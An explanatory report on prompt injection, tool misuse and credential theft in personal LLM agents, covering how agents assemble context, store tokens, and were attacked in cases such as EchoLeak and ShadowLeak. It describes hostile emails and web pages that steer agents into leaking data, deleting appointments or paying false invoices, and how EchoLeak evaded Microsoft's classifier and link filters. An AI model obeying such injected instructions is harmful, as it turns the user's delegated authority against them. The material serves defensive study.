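# Prompt Injection, Tool Misuse and Credential Theft in Personal LLM Agents

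## Personal agents, their tools and their credentials

A personal agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM) that acts for one user through that user's data, devices and accounts. A chatbot returns text for the user to act on, but a personal agent can send mail, move appointments or place orders itself, because the user has connected it to the services that do these things. Security researchers are particularly concerned about three threats to such agents. In prompt injection, someone gives the agent instructions they have no right to give, often by hiding them in an email or a web page. Tool misuse is the use of a legitimate function of the agent, such as sending mail, for a purpose the user did not authorise. In credential theft, someone obtains a password, key or token that they can then use without the agent. All three threats depend on which text reaches the model and which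 permissions and secrets the program around the model holds.

### From voice assistants to agents

In *Personal LLM Agents*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2024) defined personal agents as LLM-based agents "deeply integrated with personal data, personal devices, and personal services". In January 2024, after talking to 25 senior engineers, researchers and managers at eight companies that work on phone assistants, smart-home systems and in-car assistants, they judged the software to be at a very early stage. Most commercial assistants at the time used templates, in which a developer defined each supported task in advance with sample phrases and fixed steps for carrying it out. These assistants handled the supported tasks reliably but were of little use for anything else.

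An LLM can work out the steps for a task that no developer foresaw. Li and colleagues ranked agents on five levels by how much of the work the user hands over. A level 1 agent follows steps that someone else has set. If the user asks a level 3 agent to tell Alice about tomorrow's schedule, it finds the schedule in the calendar and chat history and chooses how to send it. A level 5 agent reads and answers the user's mail without the user stepping in.

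Some 2026 products come close to parts of that last description. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, tried OpenAI's agent Dots around its launch in September. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the agent declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and searching city websites.

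### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source project from November 2025, is the best-known agent that runs on the user's own machine. The user installs it on a laptop, a spare desktop or a rented server and talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

Other agents run on the provider's computers. Meta's Muse works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta sets aside for the user. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email, calendar or health information on command. Muse also makes purchases through Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. Muse is open to people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Dots is available only to paying ChatGPT users. Shipper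 (2026), in *Vibe Check*, grouped it with OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bots as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

Browser agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, operate websites by opening pages, clicking and filling in forms, often on sites where the user has logged in. Agents for mail and office work reach the same material by connecting directly to the applications. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, announced one such agent, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026. It works across connected apps and files, produces documents and spreadsheets, and can run on a schedule or in response to an event, so a task may start while the user is away. The groups overlap a good deal. Muse, for example, has its own browser and also connects to mail.

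About three weeks after Muse launched on 8 September 2026, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. In late October Meta reported over 10 million users, but that is a total rather than a weekly count, so it does not show that use tripled in a month. Mark Zuckerberg said on the company's earnings call that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse used it daily, and he named connecting it to email or calendars among the popular uses (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

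The available figure for OpenClaw is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports over 330,000 stars in May 2026, and the consultancy Kanerika (2026) reports more than 390,000 for November. Stars are bookmarks that show interest, but many people who star a project never install it.

### One task, step by step

A user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's mail and add any appointments to the calendar. The *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation describes the stages each request passes through, and other agents work in much the same way.

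1. The user sends the request from a messaging app. The agent's runtime, which is the conventional program around the model, matches the request to a conversation and gathers the text that the model will need: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, files of background information, earlier messages and the request itself. This gathered text is the context.
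2. The runtime sends the context to the model. The model has no access to the mailbox. It outputs a short structured text that names the mail tool and the parameters for the call, for instance all unread messages since midnight.
3. The runtime checks the parameters against the tool's schema, a formal description of the input that the tool accepts. It then calls the mail service, using a credential it has stored for the purpose.
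4. The mail service returns three messages: a newsletter, a note from a colleague, and a dentist's offer of an appointment on Thursday at ten. The runtime adds all three to the context and calls the model again.
5. The model outputs a call to the calendar tool that lists Thursday's entries, and the runtime adds the result to the context. Ten o'clock is free. The model's next output is a call that creates the appointment.
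6. The calendar service returns a confirmation. On the fourth model call the output is a summary of the mail with no further tool call, so the runtime delivers the summary to the user, saves the transcript and stops.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation as a repeated sequence of thought, action and observation. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a model on its own by this feedback, in which the result of each action becomes input to the next decision. The loop in the example repeats four times and takes perhaps a minute, but OpenClaw's default limit on one model's attempt at a task is 48 hours.

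The model keeps nothing between calls, so the runtime resends the context each time with the latest result added. By the last call, the context contains text from many authors.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's developer |
| Descriptions of tools and skills | The developer, or whoever published the skill |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Mostly the agent itself |
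| The request | The user |
| Three emails | A newsletter's publisher, a colleague, a dentist's receptionist |
| Thursday's calendar entries | The user, and people who sent invitations |

Only the request comes from the user that morning. The runtime labels user messages and tool results in the model's input, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But the model processes everything as one sequence of text, with no separate channel for commands, and training only makes it tend to follow the labels. If the dentist's email contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it.

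### Tools, skills, the Model Context Protocol and memory

A tool is a function the agent can call to act outside the model. The mail and calendar functions in the example are tools, and other tools read files, operate a browser or run code. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, and the model chooses which tool to call largely based on the descriptions.

A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent, such as filing expenses in a particular accounting program. Wang and colleagues divide an OpenClaw skill into three layers: metadata describing what the skill does and when it applies, instructions telling the model how to do the work, and resources (templates, reference documents and scripts). Installing a skill therefore adds both text that goes to the model and programs that the computer can run. Much of this text and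 code comes from strangers, who publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in 2024. For example, a mail provider can run an MCP server, a program that gives any compatible agent a list of its tools and their schemas and then answers calls to them. One server can serve many agents, so developers don't have to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent and service. The server's tool descriptions and the results of each call go into the model's context.

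Memory is whatever the agent stores and brings back into the context later. Short-term memory covers the current conversation, while long-term memory persists after it ends, in files or in a vector database, which finds stored passages by similarity of meaning. If the user once mentioned disliking early appointments, the runtime can later retrieve that note and add it to the model's context. It can also retrieve a sentence that the agent copied from someone's email a month earlier, and there may be no record of where that sentence came from.

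### How OpenClaw fits together

OpenClaw is the personal agent that security researchers have described in most detail, partly because anyone can inspect its code. Its central component is the gateway, which OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes as a single long-running process that manages every messaging channel, from WhatsApp and Signal to Slack. Phones and other computers can join it as nodes, each declaring what it can do. The gateway authenticates whoever connects and passes messages to the runtime, which assembles the context and calls the owner's chosen model, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another supplier. Tool calls then go to what Wang and colleagues call execution nodes: the file system, the command line, the browser and the interfaces of the operating system. Text typed into a chat app can therefore lead to a command being run on the owner's computer.

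OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each gateway has a single trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who do not trust one another should have separate gateways with separate credentials. This assumption covers who may talk to the agent, but it does not make the material the agent fetches trustworthy. Even a private gateway with one owner brings in mail from anyone who knows the owner's address.

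OpenClaw changes quickly. The surveys by Jin and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both date from May 2026. In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) described changes to installation, memory, skills, plugins and security. The project's current documentation is therefore a better guide to details such as where the program stores its data.

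### Credentials

A credential is a secret that proves identity or permission to a service. In the inbox example, the agent needed a separate credential for the mail, the calendar, the messaging app and the company that runs the model. Agents mostly use four kinds of credential.

| Credential | What it usually opens | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The whole account, often including its security settings | Until the user changes it |
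| API key, a long code that identifies a program or its owner to a service | Whatever the service allows that key, sometimes a whole account | Often until someone revokes it |
| OAuth access token | The permissions that the user approved | Often an hour or so |
| Session cookie, which a website leaves in the browser after login | Most of what the logged-in user can do on the site | From minutes to months, or until logout |

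OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an account without learning its password. The user logs in on the mail provider's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues the agent a token limited to those permissions, which are called its scope. A token for the inbox task needs to cover reading mail and writing calendar entries. If the user also approves sending mail, the token allows something the task doesn't need.

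Expiry is the time after which a service refuses the credential. Because access tokens expire quickly, providers often also issue a longer-lasting refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens so that the user does not have to log in again every hour. Someone who copies the refresh token may also be able to exchange it for new access tokens.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means the service grants access to whoever presents them without checking who that is. API keys and session cookies generally work the same way. Because a site issues a session cookie after login, someone who presents a copy can often skip both the password and any second check, such as a code on the user's phone. Some services tie a token to a cryptographic key on one device, which makes a copy of the token alone useless elsewhere. Anyone with a copy of an ordinary bearer token can do whatever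 its scope allows until it expires or someone revokes it.

An agent that acts at any hour has to store its secrets where its runtime can read them without asking the owner. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists these locations in unusual detail. The main configuration file may contain tokens, and a folder holds the credentials for channels such as WhatsApp. One database stores the access and refresh tokens for MCP connections, and each agent has another for its logins to model providers. Transcripts can also contain secrets if the user pasted a password into the chat or a tool returned one. OpenClaw advises owners to assume that anything in the program's data directory may be sensitive. The identity company Auth0 describes a single file that holds the tokens and keys for all connected services. OpenClaw's own list shows several stores, though on a typical installation they are all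 under one directory.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* states that OpenClaw needs the user's passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies to function as designed. The company sells security products, and its description fits an agent with every feature switched on. A user who connects only a calendar gives the agent much less.

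A hosted agent's secrets are stored on the provider's systems. When a browser agent logs in to a shop, the shop's cookie stays in a remote browser, so OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* recommends clearing that browser's data after sensitive sessions. OpenAI also tells users not to type passwords into messages, but to enter them in a mode where the user operates the browser directly.

That advice reflects a distinction, common to all these systems, between using a credential and seeing it. The model does not need to see a credential to use it. In the inbox example, the runtime attached the mail token to the call, and the token never entered the context. But the agent's other tools can undo this separation. If the agent can also read any file on the computer, including one that contains the token, a single call to the file tool is enough to put the token into the context.

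### Confidentiality and integrity

Much of the literature sorts harms to agents using two terms from information security, confidentiality and integrity. Li and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of the user's private data against unnecessary or unauthorised disclosure. They use integrity to mean that the agent behaves as intended and that no malicious party has deliberately changed or influenced its behaviour. This is broader than the traditional meaning, which concerns whether someone has altered data without permission. They use a separate term, reliability, for errors that arise inside the agent without an attacker.

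If the agent in the example books the dentist for Tuesday because the model misread the email, that is a reliability failure. If it deletes Thursday's other entries because of an instruction in the newsletter, that is an integrity failure, although no outsider has learned anything about the user. If the same instruction had led it to send the colleague's note to the newsletter's publisher, confidentiality would have failed as well.

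## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content, meaning text or images written by a person with no right to instruct the agent, and the agent follows them against its user's purpose. For example, a sentence in a newsletter might lead an agent to delete Thursday's appointments. The attacker needs no password or access to the user's computer, only an address to write to or a page that the agent might open. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not need to do anything. This is a particular concern for agents that check mail on a schedule.

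### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, usually the developer's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent whose developer has told it to keep a pricing algorithm confidential. A customer tells the agent to disregard that rule and explain the algorithm. The customer is logged in and is allowed to use the agent, but not to change its rules.

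Jailbreaking also comes from the person in the conversation. It targets the safety training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests from anyone. In Siu and colleagues' example, a researcher asks a biology agent how to turn anthrax into a weapon. The agent should refuse that request whoever makes it, whereas a company auditor might have good reason to ask about the pricing algorithm. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore still leak the pricing algorithm.

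David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides text in a CV telling the LLM to approve it for interview. The candidate never addresses the LLM directly, and the recruiter who uses it doesn't know the text is there.

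Some researchers define the terms differently. Those at Google, for instance, describe direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. Some cases are also borderline. For example, a user might paste a passage from a website into the chat without noticing that the site has added instructions to it. The instructions arrive in the user's own message, but a stranger wrote them, so the case has more in common with indirect injection.

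For a personal agent, indirect prompt injection is usually a greater worry than direct injection. The person addressing the agent is normally its owner, who already controls the accounts, but the mail and web pages the agent reads come from other people.

### Why the weakness exists

Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive their whole context as a single sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence enforces who may give instructions. The model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word.

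David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits SQL, the language programs use to query them. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. A model has no such separation because it processes instructions and data in the same way. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

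*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the labels on user messages and tool results useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* after reviewing 78 papers on attacks and defences, noting that untrusted text can imitate trusted text despite the labels.

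Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly the labels affect a model's internal processing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which label surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels themselves. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. On average, it gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. The style of the passages had far more influence on the result than the labels did.

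That test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, they reworded the hostile text to keep its argument but remove the style it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that the style helps cause the failure. If a sentence in an email sounds like something the user would say, the model may give it some of the weight of the user's own words, even though the runtime has labelled it correctly.

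### Origins of the indirect form

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. At first, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the instructions come from someone other than the user. The paper demonstrated such attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whichever page the user had open, and text on that page could steer the chatbot even when it was invisible to the user.

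Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They listed several ways an attacker could deliver instructions, including web pages found by a search engine, emails, public code and images. Some of the scenarios they described required products that barely existed at the time. In one, an assistant reads a hostile email, looks up personal data and sends it out. In another, a worm spreads through assistants that can both read and send mail, each passing the hostile message on to other people's assistants. Agents connected to a mailbox now have the abilities these scenarios require.

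### A definition that depends on context

The 2023 work left open what exactly counts as an injection. Agents often need to follow instructions that they find in data, so a common definition of an injection, any instruction found in data, is too broad. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow a recipe from a website or to set up a program according to its manual.

Siu and colleagues try to solve this by judging each action in context, based on who has authority, what the user asked for, what has happened so far and where information may go. They define four security properties and illustrate them with a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

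| Property | What it requires | How the cooking assistant could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's objective is permissible, and the agent's course of action as a whole still serves it | The user wants ingredients, and the agent also starts shopping for a skillet |
| Action alignment | Each individual action serves the objective | The user wants recipe suggestions, and the agent switches on the microphone to record the room |
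| Source authorisation | The instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user | A recipe page chooses the card that pays for the groceries |
| Data isolation | Information goes only where its source has permission to send it | The agent mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

Direct injection and jailbreaking both violate task alignment. In direct injection, the user's objective conflicts with the developer's, while in jailbreaking, the user's objective is outside what the agent should do. Indirect injection requires both that an unauthenticated source caused the action and that the action does not serve the user's objective.

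Suppose the user asks the agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe says to bake at 350°F. The source of that instruction is not authenticated, but following it serves the user's objective, so only one of the two conditions for prompt injection holds.

Now suppose the agent is summarising customer emails, and one of them contains a request to send all the customer data to an outside address. This source is also unauthenticated, and sending the data does nothing to produce a summary, so both conditions hold and the action is an indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks only for commands in outside text cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, because both texts contain a command.

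The definition also requires the agent to act. If it reads the email and ignores the request, someone has attempted an injection but none has occurred.

### The recipe page that chooses the payment card

The payment card in the table is a harder case. The user tells the agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the agent follows an instruction on the recipe page to charge a particular one of the user's cards. Siu and colleagues state that task alignment and action alignment both hold, since the agent is still buying dinner and paying with a card is part of buying. But they call this a violation of source authorisation, because only the user should decide which card to use.

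Their own definition of indirect injection does not cover this case. It requires an action that fails to serve the objective, and they have just said that this one serves it. The formula they give for security as a whole has a similar problem. In simplified form, an action is secure when

**T and A and (S or A) and D**

where T is task alignment, A is action alignment, S means that every source whose instructions caused the action is authenticated, and D is data isolation. The "or A" in the brackets is there for recipes, so that an outside instruction is acceptable if it serves the user's objective. However, the formula already requires A on its own. If A is false, the action is insecure whatever the brackets contain. If A is true, the brackets are true as well. S therefore never changes the result, and the formula reduces to T and A and D. Siu and colleagues describe each of the four properties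 as individually necessary, but in this formula source authorisation does no work.

The formula can now classify the card payment as insecure only if data isolation (D) fails. The framework's permission map records which sources may send information to which destinations. If the recipe site may not send anything to the payment service, D fails and the formula's result matches the text. But this depends on how the map is drawn. If a single shop tool handles both the basket and the payment, the recipe site needs permission to send information to it so that the agent can order the ingredients. That permission also lets the site influence the choice of card, because the map doesn't limit which decisions the information may affect.

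Removing "or A" would make the card payment a violation, but it would also make the oven temperature one. The cases differ in which decisions the user has left to someone else. A person who asks for a recipe leaves the ingredients and the temperature to its author, but not the method of payment. Asking whether an action serves the objective doesn't capture this difference, because one action can involve several decisions and the user may have delegated only some of them.

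*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank transfer to show how data can influence an action without authorising it. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer depends on that number, but the tool has no authority to change the recipient the user chose. If text returned by the tool changes the recipient to Mallory, the transfer is unauthorised, even though the user did request a bank transfer.

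Ahad and colleagues also tested whether measuring influence can reveal that an action is unauthorised. They built 24 matched cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary detail changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. This harmless change made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, under both models used for scoring. On average, it moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

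This is awkward for Siu and colleagues' definition, which treats any input that caused an action as an instruction, including Alice's account number. They acknowledge the related limits that nobody can yet reliably trace which input caused a model's action, and that influence comes in degrees while their definition requires a yes-or-no answer. Their two conditions still distinguish the recipe from the request for customer data. For cases like the card, a definition also needs a record of what the user delegated, which users seldom spell out.

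### Persistence through memory

An injection often stops working when the conversation that contains it ends, but long-term memory can prolong its effect. Suppose an agent reads a web page while researching office furniture, and text on the page leads it to save a note that the user prefers a certain supplier. A month later, in a new conversation, the user asks for a new chair, the runtime retrieves the note, and the agent orders from that supplier. To the user, the agent appears to be remembering a preference. Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning.

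Greshake and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that an injection could persist if the system copied it into memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated a delayed version of this attack on models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Outside content caused the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, and that fact could affect later conversations, including which tools the assistant called. The attack did not need to be tailored to each model, and warnings added to the model's instructions protected against it inconsistently.

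The delay makes the cause hard to find. Checking that day's mail and web pages for hostile instructions would find nothing, because the hostile text arrived weeks earlier. When the agent first reads the page, the runtime can label the text as tool output, but once the agent has rewritten it as a note, the text may return to the context as part of the agent's own records. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. It also noted that saving and retrieving notes more readily helps agents with long tasks but gives poisoned notes more chances to get in and be used.

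A poisoned note does not have to contain a command. Siu and colleagues describe a document which falsely states that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases. The agent stores the statement and later grants Alice access when she asks for it. A search for hidden orders would miss this sentence because it reads like an ordinary fact, but defining an instruction by what it causes would include it.

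Siu and colleagues also observed that tests of agents usually clear the memory between tasks, so they miss this kind of attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) kept the memory and followed poisoned information through 155 multi-session tasks, using five memory systems. All five were susceptible, but the effect on the agent's later behaviour varied substantially between them, so the design of the memory matters as well as the choice of model.

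### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of indirect injection in a widely used product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Microsoft's office programs and can read the emails and files its user can open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential information from Copilot by sending one email.

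The employee who received the email did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot would search for relevant material and bring the attacker's email into the context alongside internal documents. The model would then follow the email's instructions and include confidential information in its answer. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the answer would be formatted so that displaying it made the employee's software automatically send the data to an outside server.

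Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and restrictions on which servers the program could contact, but the attack got past all three. The email got past the classifier partly because it read like a normal business request to a human colleague.

Aim Security reported the problem privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that long predates language models. David C would probably object to the label, since he argues that developers who treat prompt injection as another form of code injection will expect a complete fix.

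Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using a prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a commercial product had a serious weakness despite several layers of protection, but not that criminals stole anything. It clearly fits Siu and colleagues' definition of an injection, because an outside sender caused the disclosure and it did nothing to answer the employee's question.

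A related weakness called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how hidden text in an email could lead the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to an outside website. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its own computers. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. No public evidence of victims emerged either.

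### Injection on the public web

Several teams searched ordinary websites for injection attempts in 2026. They generally call the text itself an injection, whether or not an agent has followed it, so their figures count attempts.

In April, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Google's Gemini model to classify the results, and checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection.

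Some of the real attempts were pranks, such as an instruction for AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Others were meant to get a business recommended over its competitors or to keep AI agents away from a site. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context, which would not count as injection under Siu and colleagues' definition if it served the reader's request. A small number of attempts were aimed at stealing data, and some at making an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged these to be unsophisticated and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

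Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, and three months is a short period for inferring a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (a host is roughly a single website or server). Adding results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to about 15,400 instances. They sorted these by apparent purpose, with some instances in more than one category.

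| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

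Site operators had themselves placed about four-fifths of the instances in the Common Crawl sample. Much of the text, including many of the attempts to spoil output, was aimed at programs that collect data from websites. Khodayari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between site owners and automated data collection. Very few instances tried to steal data from an agent's user, which is the main concern for personal agents. Hidden instructions are still rare, at eight pages in a million, and most of those pages are not traps for a personal agent's owner, although Help Net Security, in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

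The researchers also tested the text they had collected by asking 13 models to summarise web pages containing it, in 5,200 trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The tests used fairly crude attempts that were already online, and a skilled attacker could do better.

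About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. One such place is the HTTP header, technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined headers from 217 million web responses for the security company Signals Corps. She found 7,959 sites sending text aimed at AI agents but classed only 30 cases as injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted header injections on 1,640 hosts. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Khodayari and colleagues searched more sources and treated every header containing one of their phrases as an injection. Signals Corps also checked llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read, and found two attempts among 113,457 sites.

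Some attackers clearly want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent with access to a wallet might make such a payment, but one that can only summarise a page could not.

These studies looked at the public web, whereas EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email. Common Crawl contains no private inboxes, calendars or shared documents, and it leaves out most social media. Google and Khodayari et al. also began by searching for known phrases, which an email written as an ordinary request to a colleague, like EchoLeak's, might not contain. The low counts are therefore reasonable evidence about public web pages, but very little evidence about how often people send hostile instructions to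 the inboxes that personal agents read.

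## Delegated authority: why a hijacked agent can do more harm than a misled chatbot

Delegated authority means the permissions an agent holds because a user or an organisation granted them. It is the main reason why a prompt injection in an agent worries security researchers more than the same injection in a chatbot. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent reads text written by strangers.
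2. It sometimes follows instructions in that text.
3. It holds authority that those strangers lack.
4. Its actions take effect without a person checking each one.

If all four are true, a stranger whose text the agent reads can sometimes act with the user's authority, though this does not show how often that happens. The possible damage depends on what the user has connected to the agent. David C puts the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker who can only send emails will usually achieve less, because they cannot see which tools the agent has or correct a call that fails.

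### Support for the premises

The first premise is true of any agent that handles mail. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can email the agent. A user could restrict the agent to known senders, but it would then miss legitimate messages from new ones, such as a new dentist.

The second premise follows from the way models process text, though success rates vary widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company paid Trajectory Labs to conduct, in which 72 indirect injection scenarios were each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models when an automated check reviewed each action, and without that check the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with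 a similar check and 19.03% of the time with full access. The test used programming agents, and the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model.

The argument requires only that the agent sometimes follow such instructions. At a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker would need about 770 independent attempts for an even chance of one success, and 770 emails cost almost nothing to send. The argument would fail if the true rate were zero, but 720 attempts without a success cannot establish that it is. Willison welcomed the results in August 2026 and asked for more independent confirmation.

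The third premise follows from an agent's purpose, since an agent without the user's permissions could not do the user's errands. These permissions also tend to be broader than the errand requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user who asks an agent to summarise and send a report has stated a goal, while the agent's token only permits sending email. The token does not record which report the user meant or who should receive it.

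An agent that asked for approval before every action would make the fourth premise false, but in practice people approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

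The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Fewer users will therefore check each action themselves, but the software may stop more of the dangerous ones. The argument depends on the lack of a reliable check, whether by a person or a program. Someone who approves nearly everything is not a reliable check, and a program that misses 11% of dangerous commands is only partly reliable.

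### The same text in a chatbot

Suppose a newsletter in the user's inbox contains hidden instructions. In one case, the user pastes the morning's mail into a chatbot with no tools or memory. In the other, an agent fetches the mail itself. The chatbot and the agent run on the same model, which follows the instructions in both cases.

| What the hidden text asks for | Chatbot without tools | Agent with mail, calendar and payment tools |
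|---|---|---|
| A false statement in the summary | The user reads a false statement | The user reads a false statement |
| A colleague's note sent to an outsider | The chatbot can draft the message | The agent can send it |
| Deletion of Thursday's appointments | The chatbot can recommend deleting them | The agent can delete them |
| Payment of a false invoice | The chatbot can tell the user that payment is due | The agent can pay |

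Baek and colleagues observe that many failures of a standalone model have no effect beyond the generated text unless a person or another program acts on it. An attacker who uses the chatbot to get the false invoice paid must also deceive the user, who may notice that they never ordered anything.

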